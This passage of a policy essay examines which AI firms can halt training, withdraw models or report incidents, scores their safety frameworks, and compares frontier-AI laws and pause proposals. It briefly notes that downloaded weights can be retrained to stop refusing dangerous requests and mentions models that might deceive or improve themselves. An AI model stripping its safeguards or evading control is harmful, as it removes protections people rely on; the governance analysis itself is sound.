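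The last question matters least when a firm decides on its own to halt its training. Antitrust law becomes a concern only when rivals agree on a halt. Withdrawing a model may breach contracts with customers, and an incident report may contain their confidential data. *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI still restricted access to their models when the US government intervened in the summer of 2026. A firm that withdraws a model on its own initiative can't point to a government request if customers sue, so its contracts should reserve the right to suspend service.

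### The answers, firm by firm

The table applies the six questions to three acts. The answers come from public documents and known events, and nobody outside these companies has checked most of the internal arrangements.

| Firm | Halt a training run | Withdraw a released model | Report an incident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes, and it has rolled back training before; a halt of years would strain its finances | Yes, as it did in summer 2026 | Yes |
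| OpenAI | Yes; executives decide, and the board can reverse them | Yes for hosted models, no for published weights | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | Yes, but outsiders can't tell who could order it against the executives' wishes | Yes for Gemini, no for the published Gemma weights | Yes |
| SpaceXAI | Yes, but it has published no conditions for doing so | Yes for hosted Grok models, no for older published ones | Partly; it may lack the staff to investigate |
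| Meta | Yes, and it has said it would at a critical risk it could not reduce | Yes for hosted models, no for published Llama weights | Yes, if staff feel free to speak up |
| Microsoft | Yes, for its own models | Yes for models on its cloud, within its contracts; no for published weights | Yes, for what it can see on its own services |
| Amazon | Yes, for its own models, but it has published no conditions for doing so | Yes for models on its cloud, within its contracts; no for published weights | Yes, for what it can see on its own services |
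| Mistral | Yes, but it has published no safety framework | No for the many models whose weights it has published | Partly; it can't see how people use downloaded copies |
| Alibaba, DeepSeek, Z.ai, Moonshot, MiniMax | Yes, unless the state objects; outsiders know little about who decides | Mostly no, for the same reason as Mistral | Partly, and more easily to Chinese authorities than to foreign ones |

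Every developer can halt its own training run. Even the weakest entries in that column reflect missing rules or promises, which a board could supply within weeks. Arguments about a pause are therefore mostly about cost and willingness, even when companies say they are unable to act.

Meta's entry in the last column reflects a different obstacle. The Future of Life Institute gives Meta some credit for its whistleblowing policy, but adds that the company has enforced a non-disparagement agreement, a contract that forbids someone to criticise the company. A firm often learns of an incident from an engineer who notices something odd, so discouraging complaints makes it less able to report incidents.

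Reporting also requires a recipient. In the United States, the federal Super Intelligence Force first met only in October 2026, and it assigned one official to establish incident reporting mechanisms, according to *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026). The World Internet Conference assessed 24 countries and lists incident reporting among the areas where fewer than 30 percent have fairly stable arrangements. A developer without an official recipient can still warn the people affected and publish what it knows.

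### Why nobody can recall published weights

The middle column depends almost entirely on whether a developer has published its model's weights. A hosted model runs on the developer's servers, so the developer can stop someone from using it by switching off their access. Someone who has downloaded the weights runs the model on their own machines, without the developer's involvement, and the developer may not know about it.

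After a developer publishes a model's weights, deleting its official copy doesn't withdraw the model, because people can get it from anyone else who has a copy. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. Running it takes far more expensive equipment, but many companies rent that out. Cancelling the licence would stop only people who respect licences, and some common licences, such as Apache 2.0, are expressly irrevocable. The developer also can't force users to install a fix, and people can train a downloaded model further so that it no longer refuses dangerous requests.

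Some users value this permanence. A hospital that runs its own copy keeps the model even if the developer stops offering it, and researchers can study the model without asking permission. Permanence also means that the developer has to do its safety work before publication.

Before releasing a model's weights, a firm still has several options. It can keep dangerous material out of the training data, so that the model can provide less of it once someone removes the refusals. It can train a test copy to stop refusing and measure what it can do, which is a better guide to the risk than testing the version that still refuses. It can offer the model through its own servers for some months and watch how people misuse it before deciding whether to release the weights. It can also publish a weaker model and keep the strongest one hosted. The World Internet Conference recommends phasing releases according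 to a model's capabilities and potential for misuse, and keeping records of downstream use and redistribution.

These tests can underestimate a model's capabilities, since later tools may draw more out of it than anyone could at the time of release. A developer of open models therefore needs a wider safety margin than one that can withdraw its model later. Stelling and colleagues found that seven of the twelve companies said little or nothing about how further training or added tools could raise a model's capabilities.

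After publication, the developer can still warn the public, help others build defences, ask hosting sites to remove the files, and hold back the next version. It is obliged to do these things even though it can't undo the release, just as the gambler is still obliged to warn his friend.

Developers that keep their weights private can lose control in the same way if somebody steals them. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) cites a study of how well AI companies had kept earlier voluntary commitments, which found that they did worst on securing model weights. Any "yes" in the middle column therefore assumes that nobody has stolen the weights.

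### What the safety scores measure

Several organisations have scored companies on safety. A low score could mean that a firm is irresponsible or that it doesn't know how to do better, though people often treat it as proof of irresponsibility. The scores are most informative when they distinguish between the two.

Stelling and colleagues, most of them at the non-profit SaferAI, scored twelve safety frameworks, the documents in which companies say how they will find and control severe risks. They used 65 weighted criteria adapted from practice in industries such as nuclear power and aviation, and scored each from 0 percent (no mention) to 100 percent (the highest possible standard). A definite commitment scored higher than a statement that the company "may" do something. One researcher scored three of the four parts, another scored the fourth, and two more checked the results for consistency.

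The scores ranged from 8 percent for Cohere to 34 percent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 percent. Stelling and colleagues found that a company would score 54 percent, three times the median, if it copied the best provision that any of the twelve had adopted on each criterion.

The gap was widest on governance, which covers matters such as risk officers, audits and board oversight. The median score was 20 percent, and a company that copied the best provisions would score 75 percent. On risk analysis, which includes setting a measurable limit on acceptable risk, the median was 17 percent and the best provisions together reached only 39 percent. Stelling and colleagues suggest that companies have not adopted governance methods that banks and airlines worked out long ago, whereas good methods for risk analysis may not exist yet. A low governance score is therefore mainly evidence that a company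 is unwilling, while a low score on risk analysis may show that it is unable, although most companies could improve even there by copying one another.

Size doesn't explain the differences. G42, a company from the United Arab Emirates that is not among the leading developers, scored 38 percent on governance, compared with 12 percent for Google DeepMind and 15 percent for Meta. SaferAI had helped G42 write its framework, which weakens the comparison. A company far from the frontier may also find strict promises easier to make because it doesn't expect to have to keep them.

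Both this study and the Future of Life Institute's index cover many of the firms in the earlier table. The last column below comes from METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by a non-profit that tests AI models.

| Firm | Framework score | Index grade, July 2026 | Published conditions for halting development, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | C+ | Yes |
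| OpenAI | 33% | C | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | C | Yes |
| Meta | 21% | D+ | Yes |
| Microsoft | 18% | Not graded | Yes |
| Amazon | 18% | Not graded | No |
| SpaceXAI | 16% | F | No |
| Z.ai | No framework | D− | No |
| Alibaba Cloud | No framework | D− | No |
| DeepSeek | No framework | F | No |
| Mistral | No framework | F | No |

For the index, seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, using public material up to 3 June 2026 and the companies' answers to a survey. The institute averaged their grades. The exact grades are less reliable than the large differences between them, because each expert could weight the indicators differently and the institute has campaigned for a pause in AI development. Meta and Google DeepMind are level in the first column and far apart in the second because Stelling and colleagues counted only written commitments, while the index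 also covers research and published test results.

Companies did worst in the area that the index calls existential safety, which includes plans for keeping control of AI systems more capable than people. The best grade was D+, for Anthropic and OpenAI, and six of the nine companies failed, according to the Future of Life Institute's summary. When even the best-funded and most safety-minded developers do this badly, the most likely explanation is that nobody yet knows how to do the job well. A company can therefore be excused for lacking a proven method, but not for building the system anyway, because it can choose not to train a model it can't make safe.

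Information sharing gives the opposite result. Anthropic received a B+, while Mistral and DeepSeek each received a D−. Publishing test results doesn't require a scientific breakthrough, so the gap between these firms reflects their priorities more than their abilities.

### How far companies kept the Seoul commitments

In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, sixteen AI companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and four more joined later. They promised to set thresholds beyond which a model's risks would be intolerable, and "not … develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep the risks below those thresholds (quoted in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, 2025). They also promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France in February 2025. ITPro's *Microsoft, Amazon, Meta, and Google just promised to halt AI development*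 noted at the time that the signatories had reserved the right to let their approaches "evolve".

By December 2025, twelve of the twenty companies had published a framework, according to METR. Some counts give eight defaulters and others six, depending on whether they include IBM and Samsung. An earlier METR list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, shows that IBM had only summarised its existing practices and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. The other six had published nothing: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI, which now calls itself Z.ai.

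Any of these companies could write such a document. Magic, a small start-up that makes coding models, published one, and IBM and Samsung are many times its size. Their failure to publish one is therefore good evidence that they gave it low priority and hardly any evidence that they couldn't write it.

The companies that published a framework kept only the easier half of their promise. Stelling and colleagues checked whether the twelve companies had defined acceptable risk in terms an outsider could verify, and all of them scored below 25 percent. A company that promises to stop at a "severe" risk, but decides for itself what counts as severe, can hardly break its promise. Vague thresholds are partly excusable because these risks are difficult to measure, but a company should still say who will decide what counts as severe.

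Changes between versions of a company's framework are more revealing, because a company that has already done something has shown that it can. In February 2025, xAI committed to having outside experts test its safeguards, but in August it said only that it "may" give them information. Google DeepMind named three internal councils in one version of its framework and replaced them with an "appropriate governance function" in the next. It also added a provision that lets it weigh a model's risk against what competitors have already released. In February 2026, Anthropic removed its commitment to pause unilaterally and explained why at length.

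The Future of Life Institute counts Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta among the companies that have weakened or dropped such pledges, in some cases by making them depend on what competitors do. A company may have a reasonable argument for this, since stopping alone could let a less careful competitor take the lead. But that argument is about whether the company should stop, and none of the four has lost the ability to halt a training run since 2024.

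An older set of commitments offers some evidence that ability matters. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scored sixteen companies on commitments they made between July 2023 and July 2024. The six highest scores, all at least 66 percent, went to the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association that publishes technical guidance on carrying out such commitments. The other ten companies averaged 40.7 percent. The guidance may have helped, or the association may attract companies that already took safety more seriously. Lack of money can't fully explain the lower scores, because Apple and Nvidia were among the ten.

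## Deciding in law which firms are covered

A voluntary commitment binds only the companies that sign it. Legislators can also bind companies that would never sign, but statutes rarely name firms, so legislators need a description that each firm can check against its own records. They usually use a threshold, which *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) defines as a simple decision rule under which anyone who exceeds a fixed value of some quantity receives more scrutiny. American banking law, for example, applies more scrutiny to banks that hold at least $250 billion in assets.

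Thresholds are always somewhat crude, because risk rises gradually and regulators can seldom measure the danger itself. In a report requested by Governor Gavin Newsom of California, Bommasani and colleagues advise legislators to start with the law's purpose. A law meant to shelter start-ups can use staff numbers or revenue, while one aimed at dangerous AI capabilities should use test results. Legislators must then ask how early a firm can know that it is covered, how hard the chosen quantity is to measure, and whether outsiders can check it. Outside checks matter because a firm left to decide for itself whether a law applies may well decide that it is exempt. Bommasani and colleagues cite an earlier AI rule in New York that had little effect for this reason.

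### Six criteria and their weaknesses

| Criterion | What it measures | How a firm can stay outside | How fast it ages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power used in training | The resources that went into a model | Learn from a stronger model's answers, or use the computing power after training | Fast, as training methods improve |
| Revenue | The size of the business | Put off selling anything | Slowly |
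| Measured capability | What a model can do in tests | Test half-heartedly | Fast, as models outgrow the tests |
| Number of users | How widely a model's failures would spread | Keep the model in-house, or publish its weights so that nobody can count | Slowly, but the figure arrives only after release |
| Features of the whole company | For example, yearly spending on AI research | Move the spending to another firm | Moderately, as budgets grow |
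| Designation by an authority | Whatever the authority may consider | Withhold information, or contest the decision | Only as fast as the authority falls behind |

Computing power is the most common criterion in AI law. A rule of thumb gives the number of arithmetic operations, *C*, needed to train a language model with *N* parameters on *D* tokens, which are words or pieces of words:

$$C \approx 6ND$$

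Training a model with one trillion parameters on 17 trillion tokens takes about 10²⁶ operations. For models that use only some of their parameters at a time, only the parameters in use count. A developer can calculate the total before training starts, and the company that runs the data centre may be able to check it.

A threshold set at a fixed number of operations becomes a less accurate guide to a model's ability each year. Suppose better methods halve the computing power needed for a given level of ability every year (the real rate is uncertain). If a model took 10²⁶ operations to train in 2025, one of the same ability would take an eighth of that in 2028, and a threshold of 10²⁶ would no longer cover it. The law then misses some capable models that were cheap to train. It also comes to cover some expensive but unremarkable models, because growing budgets let firms some way behind the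 frontier cross the same threshold.

A firm can also make a model more capable without adding to the computing power counted in its training. It can train a small model on a stronger model's answers, which researchers call distillation, and count only its own operations. Or it can let a model work longer on each question after training. Bommasani and colleagues conclude that computing power should never be the only criterion and works best, if at all, as an easily applied first filter. Some of their reviewers considered thresholds based on computing power necessary, while others wanted the report to dismiss them more firmly.

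Test results measure danger more directly, but a developer gets them only after training, which is too late to trigger duties about how to train the model. People also have to agree on which tests to trust, and a developer that runs the tests itself has little reason to try hard to show that its model is dangerous. User numbers are available even later. The European Union's Digital Services Act uses them for online platforms, with a threshold of 45 million monthly users. They suit harms that spread through wide use, but would miss a powerful model that a developer uses only for its own research.

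Revenue is easy to check in audited accounts, but it is a better indicator of whether a firm can afford compliance than of what its models can do. Bommasani and colleagues also warn against ordinary measures of company size, because Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI had fairly small workforces for their influence, while a huge company in another industry could exceed a size threshold merely by trying out AI.

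In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), written for the Carnegie Endowment, Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan proposed a different kind of company-level rule, which would regulate companies rather than individual models. The law would cover a company based on something like its total yearly spending on AI research and development, and the company's duties would extend to its conduct as a whole. They argue that much of the danger doesn't come from any one released model. A developer can guard its research secrets badly, or use an unreleased model recklessly inside the company, whatever the size of its latest training run. A spending threshold also still works when training methods change, and it exempts a start-up that spends little.

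Using research spending to decide which firms are covered doesn't really conflict with the California report, which objects to company measures that, unlike research spending, take no account of how the AI industry works. But outsiders can't easily see how much of a large company's budget goes to AI, and a firm that copies a leader's work cheaply would stay outside the law even if its model were just as dangerous.

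Legislators can authorise a public body to designate models or companies that numerical thresholds miss. Designation gives firms less warning than a threshold does, and it depends on the body having enough expert staff and information to notice such firms.

### The rules in California and New York

The governor approved the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) on 29 September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. Its text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), combines two of the six criteria. A frontier model is a broadly trained, general-purpose model that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained or started training such a model and has used, or intends to use, that much computing power. A *large* frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had gross revenues above $500 million in the previous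 calendar year.

Every frontier developer has to publish basic information about its models and report critical safety incidents. Only large ones must also publish a safety framework and follow it. Computing power selects firms roughly by their contribution to the danger, and revenue assigns the costlier duties by ability to pay.

Two details close loopholes. The count of operations includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so a developer can't avoid coverage by stopping the initial training run at 9 × 10²⁵ operations and doing the rest as fine-tuning. Affiliates are companies under common control, so a rich parent company can't avoid coverage by putting its laboratory in a subsidiary with no sales. A minority investor that doesn't control the laboratory is not an affiliate, however much it has invested.

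Because the legislature expected the definitions to become outdated, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update them by 1 January 2027 and every year after. It has to consider how early and how easily a firm can tell whether it is covered, and whether outsiders can verify the answer, much as Bommasani and colleagues advised. But the department can only make recommendations, and changing the numbers requires a new law.

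New York's governor signed the RAISE Act on 19 December 2025 and a negotiated amendment on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The 2025 version defined a large developer by its total spending on computing power for frontier models, with a threshold of $100 million. It also covered distilled models that cost more than $5 million in computing power, according to Mondaq's *New York Enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. The amendment replaced the spending test with California's revenue test, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports. This gave companies a single set of definitions for two large states, but it removed a criterion rather close to what Ball and Ramakrishnan had in mind, along with the only explicit rule on distillation in either state's law.

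The current text of New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) applies from 1 January 2027 to frontier models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York. It exempts Empire AI, a public research consortium, and academic research at the state's accredited universities. Large frontier developers must file a statement with a new state office. The office will publish a list of those that have filed, which will be the closest thing in American law to an official list of the leading AI firms.

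New York's AI safety law will depend on firms to identify themselves as covered. The state opened its registration portal on 10 November 2026, and Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) notes that neither the law nor the announcement names a company that has to use it. There is little doubt that OpenAI and Anthropic are covered, but a less famous developer has to work out its own training compute, and it will be missing from the list if it miscalculates or decides not to file. The penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day, which is trivial for a company with revenues above $500 million, though the penalty for failing to publish a safety framework can reach $1 million for a first violation.

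Illinois has also passed a frontier AI law, according to American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). It takes effect in 2027, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026). All of these state laws are exposed to federal action. In December 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that get in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). Under its own terms, SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it.

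### The European rules

The EU's AI Act places its duties for AI models on the provider, meaning whoever develops a model, or has it developed, and puts it on the EU market under its own name. The Act has no revenue test for providers, and they can be based anywhere.

The Act defines a general-purpose model as one that can competently perform a wide range of tasks. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) add a training compute threshold to make this definition easier to apply. A model probably qualifies if its training took more than 10²³ operations and it can generate text, speech, images or video. A chess program trained with 10²⁴ operations isn't covered, because it can only play chess. Models below the threshold are still covered if they turn out to be widely capable. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court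 of Justice can settle what the Act means, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

Heavier duties, including risk assessment and incident reporting, apply to models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes this risk when a model is trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American figure. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will. It can argue at the same time that its model is less capable than expected for that much computing power. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists. Bommasani and colleagues list some of the evidence it may use: the size of the training data, test results, and whether the model has at least 10,000 registered business users. The EU thus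 uses computing power much as they recommend, as a first filter whose results a regulator can correct.

A firm that modifies someone else's model becomes a provider only if the modification takes more than a third of the computing power that went into the original. Even then, the Commission generally limits the firm's duties to the modification. Providers of free, open-source models are exempt from some of the paperwork, unless their models pose systemic risk.

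These rules have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them with fines since 2 August 2026. Firms whose models were on the market before the rules began have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The EU amended the Act in July 2026 and delayed several duties for high-risk uses of AI, but Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* confirms that the amendments did not postpone the duties for general-purpose models.

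The EU and California differ most on models that a developer keeps to itself. California's definition covers a developer once it starts a large enough training run. The EU's AI Act, whose amended text is in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), excludes research and development before a model reaches the market. The Commission, however, counts some internal use as placing a model on the market, for example when a service to customers depends on it. A model used only to help build its successor might still fall outside the Act, although this is the use that worried the employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier*.

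### Four invented firms

Suppose four companies do business in California, New York and the EU.

- **Aster** trained its own model with 3 × 10²⁶ operations. Investors have given it $4 billion, none of them controls it, and it earned $120 million last year.
- **Birch** downloaded an open model that someone else had trained with 2 × 10²⁶ operations. It adapted the model for law firms, using 10²² operations.
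- **Cobalt** earns $80 billion a year and builds popular products on other companies' models. It has never trained anything large.
- **Dune** earns $2 billion and trained its best model with 4 × 10²⁵ operations.

| Firm | SB 53 | RAISE Act, from January 2027 | EU AI Act, duties for model providers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aster | Frontier developer, but not a large one | Same, so it need not register | Yes, with presumed systemic risk |
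| Birch | Not covered | Not covered | No |
| Cobalt | Not covered | Not covered | No |
| Dune | Not covered | Not covered | Yes, with presumed systemic risk |

Aster may have the most dangerous model of the four. California and New York require it to publish basic facts about that model and report critical incidents, but not to have a safety framework. The civil penalties in both laws apply only to large frontier developers, so Aster would face no civil penalty under either law if it failed to report an incident.

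Aster's position also shows that revenue is a poor measure of what an AI start-up can afford. California's legislature wanted the upper tier to cover "well-resourced" developers, and Aster, with $4 billion in the bank, can pay for a safety framework. If its revenue rises to $600 million in 2027, it will become a large developer in January 2028, possibly years after it trained the model. If Cobalt bought a controlling stake, Aster would become one immediately, because Cobalt would be an affiliate and its revenue would be added to Aster's.

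The American laws don't cover Birch because a frontier developer must itself have used 10²⁶ operations. The total for Birch's model may well exceed that figure, but others did nearly all of that computation. In the EU, Birch would need to use about 6.7 × 10²⁵ operations to become a provider of the model, and it used nearly 7,000 times fewer. Exempting a firm that teaches a model to draft contracts seems right, but the same rule would exempt a firm that trained the model to stop refusing dangerous requests, which can also take very little computing power. A rule for firms that modify models should therefore also depend on whether they have removed safeguards.

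Cobalt could pay for almost any safety duty, but none of these rules covers it, because none applies to a firm on the basis of wealth alone. It may still have duties under other parts of the AI Act if its products serve a high-risk purpose such as hiring, and ordinary consumer law applies to it everywhere. Dune must assess systemic risks for European regulators but has no duties under either American law.

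### The original developer or the firms that use its model

The American laws place their duties on the developer and hardly any on firms like Birch and Cobalt. One could argue for the reverse, since the firm using a model knows what it is for. In *Final Authority in AI Governance*, Wang (2026) argues a version of this for AI agents inside companies. A developer doesn't know its customers' contracts, local rules or approval procedures, and others suffer most of the consequences when an agent acts wrongly. Wang would therefore give the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, the final say over each important action.

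Wang compared official frameworks from the EU, the United States, Singapore, Japan and Canada and found that none gives the developer sole authority, although the EU's comes closest. Wang's preference for deployers warrants some caution because the paper also promotes a particular technical system for controlling agents. Wang still leaves decisions about dangerous capabilities with the developer. A hospital can decide whether an agent may change a prescription, but it can't find out whether the underlying model could help someone design a pathogen.

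Rules for one party can also change what the other does. Benjamin Laufer, Jon Kleinberg and Hoda Heidari studied this using game theory in *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, and Fast Company Middle East's *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?* summarises their work. In their game, one player develops a general-purpose AI model and the other adapts it for a particular market. Each decides how much to invest in safety and in performance. A regulator can set a minimum level of safety for either or both.

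The main finding is that a weak rule for the downstream firm alone can make the product less safe than no rule at all. A rule is weak here if the minimum it sets is no higher than the firms would have reached anyway. In an invented example, the developer contributes 6 units of safety without regulation and the downstream firm adds 2, for a total of 8. The regulator then requires the downstream firm to bring the product to at least 7. The developer knows that its partner must make up any shortfall below 7, so it cuts its contribution to 4. The downstream firm complies by adding 3 instead of 2, but the product's safety falls from 8 to 7.

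Before the rule, the developer risked poor sales if it cut back, because its partner might not have filled the gap. The rule removed that risk. When suitable minimums apply to both firms, neither can leave the work to the other, and in some versions of the model both earn more while customers get a safer and better product.

The model doesn't measure the effects of any existing law, and a real developer has other reasons to invest in safety, such as its reputation with thousands of other customers. But it gives legislators a reason not to put the whole duty on the firm closest to the user. The American laws avoid this by starting with the developer, although the result for rules on both players suggests that they should place some duties on Cobalt too. For instance, they could require Cobalt to test the developer's AI model in its own products and pass on what it learns about failures.

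### Whether to spare small firms

One argument for exempting small firms is that compliance has fixed costs. If writing and maintaining a safety framework costs $5 million a year, that is 10 percent of revenue for a firm earning $50 million and 0.05 percent for one earning $10 billion. Imposing the same duty on both may drive out the smaller firm and leave the market to the companies lawmakers were worried about. Small firms are also numerous, and a regulator that has to read every firm's paperwork has less time for the few developers at the frontier. California's legislature accepted this reasoning and said it wanted to avoid "burdening smaller companies behind the frontier".

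The objection is that a model doesn't become safer because its owner is small. Bommasani and colleagues cite the Chinese company DeepSeek as a small organisation that built a hugely influential and potentially risky model. The legislature conceded in the same list of findings that smaller companies' models may pose significant catastrophic risk in future and that a further law may then be necessary. Waiting until then is risky, because a legislature can take a year or more to act and nobody can recall a model once its weights are public.

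Exemptions work better when legislators decide them separately for each duty. Reporting incidents costs a small firm almost nothing until it has one, so size is a poor reason for an exemption, and a penalty scaled to revenue could enforce the duty without ruining any firm. A size threshold makes sense for more expensive duties, such as commissioning an outside audit or running a large risk department, provided that it counts money from investors as well as sales. Any firm that trains an extremely capable model should face the full set of duties, however small it is, because a model trained cheaply is as dangerous as an equally capable one that cost more, and the firm has the money it saved on training.

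## Assigning a pause or slowdown

A law on safety frameworks does some good even if it covers only a few firms. A pause is more fragile, because developers outside it keep advancing and may overtake those that pause. The number of developers that must take part therefore depends on how long the pause must last to be worthwhile.

### The conditions for a coordinated pause

*When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 essay by Anthropic, discusses recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and train their own successors without human direction. It argues that a meaningful pause would require several well-resourced developers at or near the frontier, in more than one country, to stop under the same conditions. Each would have to be able to verify that the others had stopped. Someone would also have to specify what triggers the pause, what ends it and who adjudicates.

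Verification is the hardest of these conditions to meet. Anthropic points out that training runs are far easier to hide than missile silos, that their inputs have many other uses, and that a developer that continued in secret could take the lead. The company wrote that it expected to slow down or pause if verification systems existed and the other leading developers did too. This expectation is weaker than a conditional commitment, a promise to act if others do, because the company can change its mind without breaking a promise.

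Fortune (2026) presumed that the other developers were OpenAI, Google, xAI and Meta. All four are American, so a pact between them and Anthropic would not meet the condition about several countries. Adding Mistral, in France, would technically meet it but do little for its purpose, because the foreign competitors that most worry American companies are Chinese. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* calls the proposal "an extremely complex process of AI arms control". Anthropic cites as a precedent the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, which let American and Soviet inspectors visit each other's missile sites, but concedes that such arrangements took decades to build.

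An earlier attempt had no such mechanism. In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking all AI developers to pause their largest training runs for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed it, but no developer paused. According to Felstead's *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (2026), this was because none could be confident that the others would follow. The Future of Life Institute concedes in its *Statement* (2026) that the letter had no effect. Anthropic's Dario Amodei objects to the letter for a different reason: he argues that developers could not have used the time well, because the models of 2023 were too weak to deceive anyone or act on their own. In his view, studying them for such dangers would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

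Later in 2023, the researchers Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed a mechanism that ties a pause to evidence. As Felstead describes it, developers test their frontier models for dangerous capabilities. When a model fails, its developer stops working on it and the other developers, once notified, stop working on similar models. Researchers then investigate the danger and reduce it, and work resumes when the models meet agreed safety thresholds. Alaga and Schuett offered four designs, which differ in who is obliged to stop:

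- **Voluntary pausing.** Each developer decides for itself, under public pressure.
- **A pausing agreement.** The developers that sign promise one another to stop under stated conditions.
- **A shared auditor.** Each developer signs a separate contract with the same auditor, who runs the tests and triggers the pauses.
- **A legal requirement.** The law obliges developers to run the tests and stop if a model fails.

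The 2023 letter relied on roughly the first design. The agreement and the shared auditor both raise antitrust questions, and a law applies only within the country that passes it. All four designs also depend on tests that find the danger. Even a developer's rivals may prefer a careless test, since a failure would stop them too. Having an auditor run the tests reduces that temptation.

### Amodei's three steps and the waiting period

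Amodei's plan of September 2026 asks for much less than a pause. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, wanted outsiders to confirm that companies take enough time to make their models safe. He proposed three steps, which bind different actors:

1. **Embedded evaluators.** Amodei asked governments to require every other frontier developer to match Anthropic's promise to admit outside experts.
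2. **Democratic coordination.** Frontier developers in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government support where the law stands in the way. This would cover Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI, and perhaps Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral, depending on who counts as being at the frontier.
3. **Global coordination.** The United States and other democracies would negotiate with authoritarian governments. Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Alibaba would come under an obligation only through their own government.

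ABC News reports that Amodei thought the most feasible level of the third step was a ban on a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. He thought an agreement to test models before release would be harder to reach, and a speed limit on self-improving AI harder still. He argued that each side would give up little strategic advantage by slowing from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast", and compared this limit to treaties that capped the number of missiles but left each country its deterrent.

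OpenAI's position in September was less specific. Beyond matching the first step, Altman welcomed a "federal framework" of safety standards, but ABC News reports no figure from him for how much OpenAI would slow down. OpenAI also said it would not go public in 2026 while it continued its safety work, so it would not have new shareholders to satisfy from a public offering that year. By December, Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, was describing OpenAI as another company that wants to pace. Neither company can tell from a shared wish to pace how much the other will slow down, so that wish can't serve as an assignment.

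Critics also asked who should set the pace. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, observes that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public when its chief executive proposed a slowdown. If every firm slows by the same proportion, the leader stays ahead. The speed limit could still be a good idea, but this objection is a strong reason for someone other than Anthropic to set it.

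In his next essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei (2026) listed five principles for legislation, including a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. The passage appears in Lifland (2026), *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*. A company that trained a frontier model with significantly greater capabilities could not use it to improve future frontier models for an initial period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, which a government agency could extend. As legislation, this would bind every frontier developer under American jurisdiction, whether or not it agreed.

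Anthropic meanwhile adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) reports that the wait could grow over time and that the company had also postponed its next model. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) reproduces the wording, which covers "each model that advances the frontier" and research "aimed at improving the capabilities" of later ones. Anthropic can still use the new model for safety research immediately. The wording doesn't specify who decides whether a model advances the frontier.

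Lifland, who works on forecasts at the AI Futures Project, estimated how much these waits would delay AI progress. If the 60-to-90-day rule began in January 2027 and applied to every small improvement, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months. It would delay the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months, because the waits add up over successive models. A 14-day rule would cause delays of two weeks and four weeks, respectively. Anthropic's six-week postponement of a training run would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, since its researchers keep working during the wait. All of these estimates are middle values from very wide ranges.

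Häggström thinks the pledge is hopelessly small. He had compared AI development to driving at 90 kilometres an hour through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and Amodei's first essay to a proposal to slow to 50. After Amodei's second essay, he changed the 50 to 85. He assumes, optimistically in his view, that six more generations of Anthropic's models will follow once self-improvement takes off, so the 14-day waits would total 12 weeks.

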